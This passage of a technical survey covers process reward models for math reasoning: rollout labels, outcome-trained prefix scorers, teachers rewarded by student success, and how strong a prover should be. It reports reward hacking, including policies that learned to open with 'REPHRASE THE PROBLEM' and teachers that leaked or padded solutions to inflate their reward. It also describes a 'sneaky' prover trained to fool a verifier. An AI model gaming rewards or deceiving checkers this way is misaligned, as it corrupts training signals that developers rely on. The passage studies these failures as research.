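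The average also hides a weakness on hard problems. On olympiad problems, the PRM with the 1.5-billion-parameter annotator accepted only 45.4% of the sound solutions, against 87.3% for the PRM trained on human labels. This may be because problems that the small completer rarely solves were dropped, which left few hard problems in the training data. In a sample of 60 errors, a *SCAN* PRM caught 15 of 20 calculation mistakes, but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones. *SCAN* also accepts solutions with right answers without checking their steps, so it can't catch a wrong step in a solution that still reaches the right answer.

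### When the completer fixes the mistake

Dividing by the unaided solve rate doesn't distinguish rollouts that build on a step from rollouts that discard it. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that a step's correctness shouldn't depend on which model continues from it. They have Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judge whether a later step in each successful rollout explicitly revises or rejects the step being labeled. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. Both successes after "$3y=29$" would then count as failures, and the hard label would correctly become 0.

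The judge's task is easier than marking the step from scratch, because the rollout already identifies the mistake. Seven completers with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters produced hard labels that were 61.0% to 66.5% accurate on human-labeled steps from PRM800K. The correction raised accuracy to between 66.7% and 69.3%. Making the completer larger improved accuracy only slightly by itself. Among the general-purpose models, labels were 61.0% accurate with 7 or 14 billion parameters and 63.1% accurate with 32 billion.

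The judge can't help when the completer fails after a correct step, because a later failure is no evidence about the earlier step. For these cases, Xie and colleagues use the PRM to revise its own training labels. They train it on the filtered labels, have it score every step, and replace any label that differs from its score by more than a threshold. They then train it again, continuing for three rounds with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

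The three main PRMs each have 7 billion parameters and were trained on the same 128,000 solutions. The first, trained on plain hard labels, scored 30.4 on ProcessBench. Removing self-corrected successes raised the score to 44.3, and the rounds of relabelling raised it to 57.4. In one example, a solution includes the false step that 481 is prime (it is 13 times 37). The first PRM gave this step 88.9 out of 100, while the final one gave it 35.8.

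Relabelling assumes that, after filtering, when the PRM strongly disagrees with a label, the label is more often wrong. This is risky because roughly three in ten labels were still wrong on the PRM800K test. The assumption evidently held well enough here, perhaps because the errors were irregular enough that the PRM learned the broader pattern instead. If a completer failed on every problem of a certain type, it would produce consistent errors, and the PRM might learn them and confirm them in each round.

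The benefit is also much smaller when the PRM only chooses among finished solutions. With a 14-billion-parameter policy, Best-of-8 accuracy rose from 71.5% with plain labels to 75.9% with the full method, but a majority vote without a reward model reached 75.8%.

### Are more labels a substitute for reliable ones?

Rollout labels are cheaper than human ones, so a developer can collect many more of them. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, tested whether this quantity makes up for the noise in the labels, using problems that include images. Their dataset has 565,000 solutions and 3.17 million steps, each with 16 rollouts and a hard label. Only 3.6% of the steps are labelled "wrong". Training on a random quarter of the solutions gave a PRM only moderately worse than training on all of them.

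The choice of solutions mattered more. The team built two other subsets of the same size, one from the solutions with the lowest average solve rates and one that favoured solutions with both correct and incorrect steps.

| Quarter of the data | Steps labelled wrong | Average solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.6% | 0.859 |
| Lowest solve rates | 12.6% | 0.601 |
| Mixed steps | 11.0% | 0.716 |

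The mixed subset gave the best PRM, followed by the low-rate subset and then the random one. Both special subsets beat the random one because extra examples of errors help. But the mixed subset had slightly fewer errors than the low-rate subset, and Li and colleagues attribute its better result to more reliable positive labels. Many steps in the low-rate subset count as correct because one or two of 16 attempts succeeded, often after the completer corrected itself. These steps affect training in the same way as wrong steps labeled correct.

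Their analysis shows how flipped labels drown out the useful ones. Let $q$ be the probability that an ideal PRM gives to a step being correct, and suppose that noise flips its label with probability $\eta$. In their simplified model, the average squared size of the training update from that step is proportional to

$$(1-4\eta)\,q(1-q)+\eta.$$

Without noise, this is $q(1-q)$, so the steps the ideal PRM is least certain about have the most influence. At $\eta=0.25$, the first term vanishes, and every step has the same influence regardless of how informative it is. Real label errors vary with the step and the completer, so the formula illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the size of the effect.

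Li and colleagues then ranked solutions by both how evenly they mix correct and incorrect steps and the average solve rate of the steps labelled correct. For one of their base models, training on the top 10% worked as well as training on the full dataset and took 95.5% less compute. Labelling still takes as much compute as before, because the ranking needs rollouts for every solution.

### Learning prefix scores without rollouts

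Every complete solution contains one continuation of each of its prefixes. If a twenty-step solution ends correctly, the policy has succeeded once from each prefix, so a developer can use that outcome to train a prefix scorer without sampling more continuations.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, do this by giving every prefix the final outcome as its label. That looks crude, since it marks every correct early step in a failed solution with a 0. The labels average out, however. If the policy succeeds from a prefix with probability $v$ and the model gives it the score $r$, the expected loss is

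$$-v\log r-(1-v)\log(1-r),$$

which is lowest at $r=v$. A single outcome is a noisy but unbiased estimate of a prefix's value, as a single rollout would be. A long prefix rarely appears twice in the data, so in practice the model has to average over prefixes that are merely similar.

Their model has no separate output for the score. It compares the probability $\pi_\phi$ that the trained model gives each token with the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from a reference model, usually its own starting version. The score for the first $t$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_t$ comes from the average log-ratio

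$$\bar v_t=\frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i\mid h_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid h_i)},$$

where $h_i$ is the text before token $i$ and $\beta$ sets the scale. An earlier method, Implicit PRM, used the same kind of ratio but trained only the total for the whole solution. Many ways of dividing that total among the steps fit the outcome equally well. A total of 2 could come from two steps worth 1 each, or from one worth 5 and another worth −3. Training the score at every prefix removes most of that freedom.

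On ProcessBench, this raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model's F1 score from 25.4 with Implicit PRM to 39.1, and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 42.2 to 45.6. The main tables don't include a PRM trained on rollout labels, so they don't show how much accuracy is lost by skipping rollouts. Weighting early prefixes more heavily made the two smallest models better at locating errors, while weighting late prefixes more heavily made them better at Best-of-N.

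The score also proved useful as a reward. Reinforcement learning with final-answer rewards alone brought the 8-billion-parameter policy to an average of 33.5% on five mathematics benchmarks. Adding the prefix scores raised the average to 36.3%, and also rewarding likely tokens that the policy had not chosen raised it to 37.7%. But the reward model still learns the chance that a particular policy succeeds from a prefix, so its scores depend on the completer, which is now the policy being trained. As the policy improves, the right score for the same prefix changes, so Gao and colleagues keep updating the reward model during training. Because they train it with added margins and balanced data, its scores rank prefixes but aren't calibrated probabilities.

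Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, learn from the same final outcomes but aim at correctness. They assume that a solution fails if and only if some step is wrong. The model gives each prefix a probability $p_t$ that it already contains an error, and training combines these into one prediction for the whole solution:

$$\hat p=\sum_t w_t p_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

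The weighted sum gives more weight to prefixes with higher error probabilities, but every prefix still affects the prediction. With $\alpha=1$ and error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the prediction is 0.61, between the plain average of 0.48 and the maximum of 0.9. The team also tried using only the largest $p_t$, since one error is enough to spoil a solution, but this turned the PRM into an ORM. It scored the solution at the last prefix, which contains the whole solution, and its scores for earlier prefixes were meaningless.

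For a comparison with rollout labels, Jia and colleagues took the *Math-Shepherd* dataset and threw away its step labels, keeping only the solutions and their outcomes. They compared the resulting PRMs with several others, including PQM, which uses rollouts to estimate the first error and then learns to rank steps. These are average F1 scores on ProcessBench:

| What supervises the steps | Llama, 3B | Qwen, 7B |
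|---|---|---|
| Hard rollout labels | 21.8 | 27.8 |
| Rollout labels with *SCAN*'s correction | 25.9 | 29.1 |
| Ranking from rollout labels (PQM) | 30.2 | 38.1 |
| Final outcome, total score only (Implicit PRM) | 30.9 | 32.5 |
| Final outcome, weighted sum | 37.6 | 40.2 |

The method clearly beats hard rollout labels here, even though the rollouts take far more computation to produce. Its lead over PQM on the 7-billion-parameter model is less certain. The team chose $\alpha=1$ because it gave the best F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench, and on the other three parts the method averages 37.3 to PQM's 36.2. Their proof that the method can recover the true step labels requires a sufficiently small $\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$, no prefix can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another, which is closer to plain averaging than to selecting the weakest prefix.

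*SCAN* scores 29.1 in this table, which is also far below the 56.8 reported in its own paper with a base model of the same size and family. This is probably because *SCAN*'s original data came from a newer model's solutions to problems chosen for reliable labels. If so, much of its advantage comes from choosing what to label, and less from correcting the labels afterwards.

Jia and colleagues' PRMs remain well behind those trained on human step labels, partly because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty steps. The team also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on PRM800K, using the dataset's human labels to mark a whole solution as wrong if any step was wrong. With these more accurate outcome labels and $\alpha=0.2$, the method performed nearly as well as a PRM trained on every human step label.

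## Can a student's success grade a teacher's explanation?

In distillation, the teacher grades the student. The student's results can also be used to grade the teacher. The teacher writes an explanation, a student works with it, and the student's result becomes the teacher's reward. Earlier work by He and Li scored a teacher's steps by the student's results, but to analyse teachers rather than train them. A student's result can show that a correct explanation is impossible to follow, which an answer checker can't do. The main danger is that the teacher just gives the student the answer.

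### Two forerunners

In *Can LLMs Learn by Teaching for Better Reasoning?*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2024) borrowed the idea that human teachers often understand a subject better after explaining it. Their teacher model solves a problem 256 times. Each solution goes into a student model's prompt as a worked example, and the student attempts three variants of the problem with different numbers, three times each. The share of correct attempts is the solution's score, and the teacher's final answer is the one whose solutions have the highest total score.

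Testing the student on variants of the problem protects against leaked answers. If the worked example solves $4x+3y=25$ and $7x+6y=49$, a student that copies "$x=1$, $y=7$" will fail on a pair of equations with different coefficients, while one that learns to eliminate $y$ can succeed.

On 181 MATH problems, GPT-4o reached 96.7% with the smaller GPT-4o mini as its student, compared with 91.7% for a majority vote over the same solutions. The method had an advantage in this comparison, because scoring the student requires correct answers to the variants, while a majority vote requires no answers. Good variants are also hard to find. When the team instead used the two most similar problems from the MATH training set, the method helped only on problems that had a close match there.

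Ning and colleagues also trained LLaMA3-8B to prefer its own higher-scoring solutions. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 29.0% to 30.4% when the score used correctness alone, and to 32.2% when it also used the student's results. Adding the student's results therefore produced only nine more correct answers. Still, those results can distinguish between solutions that a correctness check would score the same. In one example, two solutions reached the right answer, but one was needlessly long and its method didn't carry over to the variants.

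In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a small model, the verifier, checks solutions instead of learning from them. The "prover" is the policy, a much larger model from the same family. In each round, the verifier first trains to score correct solutions to grade-school problems above incorrect ones. The policy then trains in two roles, set by its prompt. In both, it earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but they must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the "sneaky" role. These solutions go into the next verifier's training data, which makes that verifier harder to fool.

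The OpenAI team compared this with training on correct answers alone, which eventually produced largely unintelligible solutions. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became worse at judging whether those solutions were right. The helpful role's solutions stayed about as easy to judge as before training, but the policy solved fewer problems than one trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the solver unchanged and trains a second model to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. It reports more legible solutions without a loss of accuracy, but leaves tests with human readers to future work.

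The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the policy's pretraining compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with equal compute, the verifier didn't become more robust and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause, but they suspect that a very small verifier can't check the solutions, and that a policy can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

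### Training a teacher on the student's probabilities

In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) trained teacher models solely to help a student understand. These Reinforcement-Learned Teachers, developed at Sakana AI, see both a problem and its written solution, and write an explanation that connects the two. They never have to solve the problem themselves, which avoids the sparse rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning. Their explanations then serve as training data for students, which see only the problem and learn to write the explanation followed by the solution.

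During the teacher's training, the student doesn't write anything. It reads the problem $q$, the explanation $e$ and the solution $s$, and the reward comes from the probabilities it assigns to their tokens. The first term measures how well the student predicts the solution after reading the explanation:

$$r_{\text{sol}}=\operatorname*{avg}_j \log \pi_S(s_j\mid q,e,s_{<j})+\alpha\min_j \log \pi_S(s_j\mid q,e,s_{<j}),$$

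where $\pi_S$ is the student's probability and $s_{<j}$ the part of the solution before token $j$. The minimum adds a little extra weight to the token that the student predicts worst.

The second term is a penalty for explanations that make sense only to someone who already knows the solution. At each token of the explanation, it compares the teacher's distribution $\pi_T$, given the problem and the solution, with the student's, given only the problem:

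$$D_i=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid q,s,e_{<i})\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot\mid q,e_{<i})\big),\qquad r_{\text{KL}}=\operatorname*{avg}_i D_i+\alpha\max_i D_i.$$

The full reward is $r_{\text{sol}}-\lambda r_{\text{KL}}$, with $\alpha=0.01$ and $\lambda=3$. The penalty resembles the one in on-policy distillation, except that here the teacher has to move towards the student.

Without the penalty, the teacher's best strategy is to repeat the solution. Suppose its whole explanation for the two equations is a ten-token sentence stating that $x=1$ and $y=7$. The student can copy this, so it might give each token of the solution a probability of 0.98. After a proper derivation, it might give each token 0.90. The first term is then $-0.02$ for the explanation that repeats the solution and $-0.11$ for the derivation, so the repeated solution scores higher.

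The penalty reverses this order. Right after the opening "$x=$", the teacher might give "1" a probability of 0.95 because it has seen the solution, while the student gives it 0.05. Treating all other tokens as a single alternative, the divergence there is

$$0.95\log\frac{0.95}{0.05}+0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.95}\approx 2.65.$$

If the other nine tokens have no divergence, the penalty is $3(0.265+0.0265)\approx 0.87$, and the copied answer's total reward is about $-0.89$. In the derivation, "1" comes after "$50-49$", where the student also gives it a high probability. If the derivation's average divergence is 0.05 and its maximum is 0.5, its total reward is about $-0.27$.

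However, this protection weakens as explanations get longer. If the same leak occurs among 300 otherwise predictable tokens, it adds only 2.65/300 to the average, and the total penalty is about 0.11. On a hard problem, the leak could add much more than that to the first term. For example, it would add 0.68 if it raised the student's probability for each solution token from 0.5 to 0.98.

The penalty also measures how familiar a step looks to the student, not whether the step is valid. A teacher that knows the answer can write fluent text that reaches the answer without justifying it. *Stepwise-Querying* (Yu, Wang and Wang, 2026) cites a finding by Lee and colleagues that explanations written towards a known answer can make worse training data, even after a filter removes those with wrong final answers. In the paper's own experiments, students trained on a teacher's explanations of an answer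 scored lower than students trained on the teacher's ordinary solutions in all 16 comparisons. Those teachers were not trained to help a student, so the result may not apply to Cetin and colleagues' teacher.

### Results against much larger teachers

Cetin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the teacher on about 17,000 mathematics and coding problems. They mainly compared its students with students trained on solutions to the same problems by DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model. Another developer had edited those solutions using a different model. Each score is a student's average accuracy across AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition), 500 MATH problems and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

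| Student and number of examples | Before training | DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 7B teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 17,000 | 39.2 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| 7B, 1,000 | 39.2 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| 32B, 17,000 | 53.2 | 71.5 | 73.2 |
| 32B, 1,000 | 53.2 | 65.6 | 71.4 |

The small teacher's explanations gave better results in all four rows, including for students more than four times its size. Some of the margins are fragile, because each student had one attempt per problem and AIME has only 30 problems. One more correct answer on AIME adds 1.1 points to the average, which is most of the 32-billion-parameter student's 1.8-point lead on the full data. The leads with 1,000 examples are larger, but a good part of them also comes from AIME.

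The team also trained teachers without parts of the reward, and then trained 7-billion-parameter students on their explanations:

| Teacher's reward | Student average |
|---|---|
| Full reward | 49.5 |
| No minimum or maximum terms | 47.4 |
| No KL penalty | 34.1 |

Without the KL penalty, the teacher learned to repeat the solution, and its students performed worse than before training. Without the minimum and maximum terms, the teacher padded its explanations until they were almost twice as long as DeepSeek-R1's. Padding lowers the average divergence, so it hides difficult steps just as it could hide a leak. With the full reward, explanations were 39% longer than DeepSeek-R1's and often included extra checks of the answer.

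Cetin and colleagues also tested the reward separately from the training. Before reinforcement learning, the teacher wrote 16 explanations for each problem. They ranked these by reward, then trained one student on all the top-ranked explanations, another on all the second-ranked ones, and so on. The correlation between the explanations' rank and the student's accuracy was above 0.89. The top-ranked explanations alone gave 90% of the improvement that DeepSeek-R1's solutions gave. This is good evidence that the reward measures something useful, at least among explanations by a teacher that hasn't yet learned to exploit it.

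The method still relies partly on a larger model. The teacher first trained briefly on text derived from DeepSeek-R1 to learn the format, and the student that supplied the rewards had also trained on such text. The method also needs a written solution to every problem.

### Rating models by how well they teach

A student's improvement can also measure a model's ability without any training. In *Teach2Eval*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four student models with 1 to 2 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions from 60 datasets. A larger model read each question, judged the student's answer and gave advice, and the student tried again. The larger model's score was the average rise in the students' accuracy after three rounds. Zhou, Cao and Ye borrow this before-and-after comparison for prefix gain, which they apply to partial solutions.

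| Model | Own accuracy | Rise in students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 79.2% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 78.9% | 10.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 76.4% | 5.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.9% | 5.6 points |

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had the highest accuracy of the 26 models but ranked eleventh as a teacher. The DeepSeek model, which was trained on a reasoning model's solutions, taught as well as a model twice its size that answered far more questions correctly.

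The teaching scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the mathematics ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, compared with 0.78 for the models' own accuracy. The 2026 version of *Teach2Eval* covers 33 models and reports correlations above 0.97 with such rankings. The score is therefore a good guide to a model's general standing, but these correlations don't show that it measures teaching. The larger model never saw the answer options, so it couldn't name the right letter, but it could still solve the problem and state the result, leaving the student only to find the matching option.

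Yu and colleagues guard against this by masking the conclusion. Their measure, stepwise explanation information gain, compares two ways of getting explanations from a teacher: one request for each step, or a single request for the whole solution. A frozen student, meaning one whose weights don't change, receives the problem, the verified conclusions so far and an explanation of the next step with its result removed. It then tries to complete the step. If $P_{\text{step}}$ and $P_{\text{whole}}$ are its success rates with the two kinds of explanation, the measure is

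$$\log_2\frac{P_{\text{step}}}{P_{\text{whole}}}.$$

For the subtraction step in the earlier equations, masking would remove "$x=1$" but could leave "$50-49$", which the student would still have to work out. With 16 explanations of each kind per step, the average was positive in 25 of 32 combinations of teacher, student and dataset. The largest average was 0.31 bits, which means a success rate about 24% higher in relative terms, and the negative averages were all small. With 24 or more explanations, all 32 averages were positive. Yu and colleagues haven't tested whether a higher value predicts better results when a student trains on the explanations.

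### The best teacher depends on the student

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, measured the results of training directly. Eleven teachers each solved 5,000 mathematics problems, and the team trained five students on each teacher's solutions, which gave 55 pairs. They repeated the whole procedure three times and averaged accuracy over four benchmarks. These are six of the teachers:

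| Teacher | Own score | Qwen-3-14B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-2.5-3B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 31.2 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 47.3 | 29.6 | 28.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 47.9 | 40.7 | 22.9 | 15.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 61.9 | 51.8 | 33.3 | 28.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 33.0 | 27.1 |
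| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 34.2 | 26.5 |

DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of the teachers itself but was not the best teacher for any student. It was nearly the best for the largest student and for LLaMA, but trailed the best teacher by 4.6 to 6.1 points for the other three. A teacher's usefulness depends only partly on the student, since Qwen-3-4B-Thinking came within a point of the best teacher for every student and GPT-OSS-120B was poor for all of them. Four of the five students are Qwen models, which may favour teachers from that family.

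These results are relevant to the KL penalty, which rewards a teacher for writing text to which the student already assigns high probability. Yang and colleagues found that the most predictable solutions weren't the best training data. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Magistral-Small's solutions had an average surprisal (negative log-probability) of 0.55 per token, and training on them gave a score of 47.6%. Qwen-3-8B's solutions had an average surprisal of 0.65 and gave 52.0%, while GPT-OSS-20B's had 1.36 and gave 42.7%.

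Their explanation is that useful text differs from the student's first choice but stays among its leading alternatives. They therefore divide the average rank of a solution's tokens in the student's predictions by the tokens' average surprisal, and a lower ratio is better. Suppose a student's first choice for starting on a pair of equations is to solve for $y$, with a probability of 0.6, and its second choice is to double an equation, with a probability of 0.1. The ratio is $1/0.51\approx 2.0$ for the first choice and $2/2.30\approx 0.9$ for the second. An opening that ranks fiftieth, with a probability of 0.001, has a ratio of about 7.2. Across the five students, the ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with accuracy after training.

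A KL penalty that is too strong would push a teacher towards explanations that are easy to predict and teach little. Cetin and colleagues chose the penalty's weight so that the parts of the reward were roughly equal in size at the start of training, and found that small changes to the weight hardly affected how the reward ranked explanations.

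## Why can a weaker model give a better step reward than a stronger one?

Cetin and colleagues reward an explanation for what a student can do with it. Setlur and colleagues similarly reward a step by how much it raises the chance that another model, which they call the prover, solves the problem. Like a completer, the prover only has to attempt the problem. In some of their experiments, a weaker prover gave better rewards than the most capable one available.

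A step's progress is the advantage that He and Li measured, with a prover $\mu$ in place of their student. If $V_\mu(h)$ is the prover's value at prefix $h$ and $Q_\mu(h,a)$ is its value after the policy adds step $a$, the progress is

$$A_\mu(h,a)=Q_\mu(h,a)-V_\mu(h).$$

A PRM trained to predict progress is a process advantage verifier (PAV). The full reward adds the prover's progress to the policy's own value after the step:

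$$r(h,a)=Q_\pi(h,a)+\alpha A_\mu(h,a),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\alpha$ sets the prover's weight. In reinforcement learning, the final-answer reward supplies the first term, because its average over the policy's solutions that continue from a step is $Q_\pi$.

### Why reward progress instead of value?

The rollout labels in *Math-Shepherd* are values, so they mix the quality of a step with the quality of everything before it. Setlur and colleagues illustrate the problem with a beam search that can keep two prefixes. The policy's solve rate is 0.60 from prefix A and 0.30 from prefix B, and it proposes three next steps from each. Progress in this example is measured with the policy itself, and the last column uses $\alpha=0.5$.

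| Step | Value after the step | Progress | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.525 |
| A2 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.450 |
| A3 | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.750 |
| B1 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.600 |
| B2 | 0.35 | +0.05 | 0.375 |
| B3 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.225 |

A search that ranks by value keeps A3 and A1, even though A1 made success less likely, and drops prefix B. Ranking by the combined score keeps A3 and B1. This slightly lowers the estimated solve rate, from 0.55 to 0.50, but keeps a second approach to the problem.

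Rewarding value can ruin the policy in reinforcement learning. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a strong prover's value $Q_\mu$ instead of its progress, the policy learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A strong prover solves most problems from the start, so it also solves them after a restatement. If its solve rate is 0.9 both before and after, the restatement earns 0.9 when the reward is value and 0 when it is progress. Setlur and colleagues describe these policies as producing only rephrasings, but the four examples they print go on to attempt the problem. Three of those attempts reach wrong answers, including one that gives the number of ways to choose 4 people from 25 as 104,005 instead of 12,650. A run that rewarded the starting policy's own values also collapsed, with test accuracy falling while the training reward kept rising.

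Subtracting $V_\mu(h)$ would make no difference if we had exact values for every possible step, because it is the same for all steps from one prefix. In practice, the policy samples only a few steps at a time, so a reward that is high for almost any step makes the updates noisy, and they can reinforce whatever the policy happened to write.

Later theory also favours progress. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that using any policy's progress as a process reward leads to the same optimal policy as rewarding the final outcome, while using values can lead to a worse one. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues blame reward hacking in this setting mainly on adding up future step rewards, which drives the policy towards steps that score highly, so they use the minimum instead of the sum. But the theorem about progress applies to a useless prover as well as a good one,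 so it doesn't help a developer choose between provers.

### Why the policy can't be its own prover

The cheapest prover would be the policy itself, but its progress adds no information to the final-answer reward. Policy-gradient training weights the gradient of each step's log-probability by the step's reward. If the prover is the policy, the reward is

$$Q_\pi+\alpha(Q_\pi-V_\pi)=(1+\alpha)Q_\pi-\alpha V_\pi.$$

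The last term is the same for every step from a given prefix, so it drops out of the expected gradient. This leaves the gradient from the final-answer reward multiplied by $1+\alpha$, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate.

A different prover's information can also be lost if training adds up progress in the usual way, crediting each step with its own progress and all the progress after it. The intermediate values cancel, so the total from prefix $h$ onwards is $R-V_\mu(h)$, where $R$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The expected gradient is again that of the final-answer reward. Setlur and colleagues avoid this by crediting each step only with its own progress.

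This choice can make the update favour a step that is worse for the policy. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that process rewards preserve the best final outcome only if their accumulated totals rank steps in a compatible order. Potential-based shaping, which builds rewards from differences in a value, meets this condition. Setlur and colleagues claim the same protection for PAVs, but it applies to accumulated rewards, and their update doesn't accumulate progress. With $\alpha=5$, the weight they used for their smallest policy in reinforcement learning, a change in the prover's solve rate can outweigh a larger change in the policy's. Suppose one step raises the policy's solve rate by 0.10 more than an alternative does, but raises the prover's by 0.03 less. Its reward is then lower by $5(0.03)-0.10=0.05$, so the update favours the alternative.

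### Too weak and too strong

A very weak prover fails from every prefix, so its measured progress is always near zero. *RLVP* (2026) describes a similar limit for partial-progress rewards in tasks that a program can check. These rewards speed up learning when the policy can reach intermediate values, and otherwise provide no signal. The paper recommends first measuring how much the reward varies across the policy's attempts, and using only the final outcome if the reward doesn't vary.

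A very strong prover has the opposite problem. In the earlier equations, it can ignore the wrong step "$10x+9y=25$", eliminate a variable correctly and still find $x=1$ and $y=7$. It also succeeds after the helpful step, so the measured progress is almost zero for both steps.

A family of provers built from one policy makes this easy to calculate. A best-of-$K$ prover samples $K$ continuations and returns a correct one if there is any. If the policy's solve rate from some prefix is $Q$, the prover's is the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts:

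$$Q_K=1-(1-Q)^K.$$

The table shows the progress that three such provers would measure for two steps, each of which doubles the policy's solve rate.

| Prover | Policy's solve rate rises from 0.20 to 0.40 | Policy's solve rate rises from 0.01 to 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| $K=1$ | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| $K=4$ | 0.28 | 0.038 |
| $K=32$ | 0.0008 | 0.201 |

On the easier problem, a prover with four attempts shows the step's benefit more clearly, but one with 32 attempts almost always succeeds even without the step. On the harder problem, the prover with 32 attempts is by far the most informative. When $Q$ is well below $1/K$, $Q_K$ is roughly $KQ$, so differences between steps grow about $K$ times and their variance about $K^2$ times. Whether a prover is too strong or too weak therefore depends on the problem and the policy, and any single $K$ is a compromise between easy and hard problems.

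Setlur and colleagues also tested prover strength in a toy task, where a small network had to write a ten-token sequence containing a hidden five-token pattern. They could set the prover's strength with one number and estimate its progress almost exactly. The policy started at a strength of 5, and only provers between 8 and 15 helped, so the useful provers were stronger than the starting policy but far from perfect. With a prover of strength 10, the policy reached full accuracy in under 1,000 training iterations, compared with more than 10,000 when it was trained on the final reward alone.

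### A bound on the policy's improvement

Theorem 3.1 in the same work is meant to identify good provers more generally. For one update from policy $\pi_t$ to $\pi_{t+1}$ with a small learning rate $\gamma$, it states that some constant $C>0$ satisfies

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}\big[V_{\pi_{t+1}}(h)-V_{\pi_t}(h)\big]\;\ge\;& C\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}\,\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi_t}\big[A_\mu(h,a)\big]\\
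&+C\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_t}\big[A_\mu(h,a)\,A_{\pi_t}(h,a)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The left side is the rise in the policy's average solve rate over a distribution $\rho$ of prefixes. The variance term measures how much the prover's progress varies across the steps the policy might write. The other term measures agreement and is positive when steps that help the prover tend to help the policy too. Setlur and colleagues call a prover complementary if its progress varies more than the policy's without conflicting too much with it.

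The theorem assumes exact values for every prefix and step, whereas a PAV only estimates progress. It also assumes a tabular softmax policy, which has a separate adjustable number for each step at each prefix, so changing the probabilities at one prefix doesn't affect the others. A language model shares its weights across all prefixes. The theorem uses an idealised update, natural policy gradient, which multiplies each step's probability by $\exp(\gamma(A_\pi+A_\mu))$ and rescales the results.

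A weak prover can do well on both terms because neither depends on its average solve rate. Suppose a strong policy is equally likely to write a helpful step or a wrong one, and usually recovers from the wrong one. These invented solve rates compare four possible provers:

| Prover | After the helpful step | After the wrong step | Variance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far too weak | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
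| Weak | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.0625 | 0.00625 |
| The policy itself | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.000625 | 0.000625 |
| Very strong | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.000025 | 0.000125 |

The weak prover solves fewer problems than the policy, but its success depends much more on the helpful step, so it gives the clearest signal. The policy doesn't imitate the prover's solutions, so the prover's accuracy doesn't limit what the policy can learn the way a teacher's accuracy often does in distillation.

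However, the published proof of the theorem contains a sign error, and the variance term doesn't survive its correction. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of solving a problem whichever of two equally likely steps it writes, while a prover always succeeds after one and never after the other. The prover's variance is 0.25, so the theorem promises a sizeable improvement. But shifting probability between the two steps can't raise a solve rate that is 1% either way. Working out the update directly, with a small learning rate, gives an improvement at each prefix of about

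$$\gamma\,\Big(\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A_\pi\big]+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A_\mu A_\pi\big]\Big).$$

The variance here is the policy's, and the prover contributes only through the agreement term. Large differences in the prover's progress help by increasing that term, but only where the two models favour the same steps. The weak prover in the table still beats the very strong one by a factor of 50. A prover might also help over many updates by steering the policy towards prefixes from which it learns faster, which a formula for a single update can't capture. The experiments therefore support using weaker provers more strongly than the theorem does.

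### Search with Gemma models

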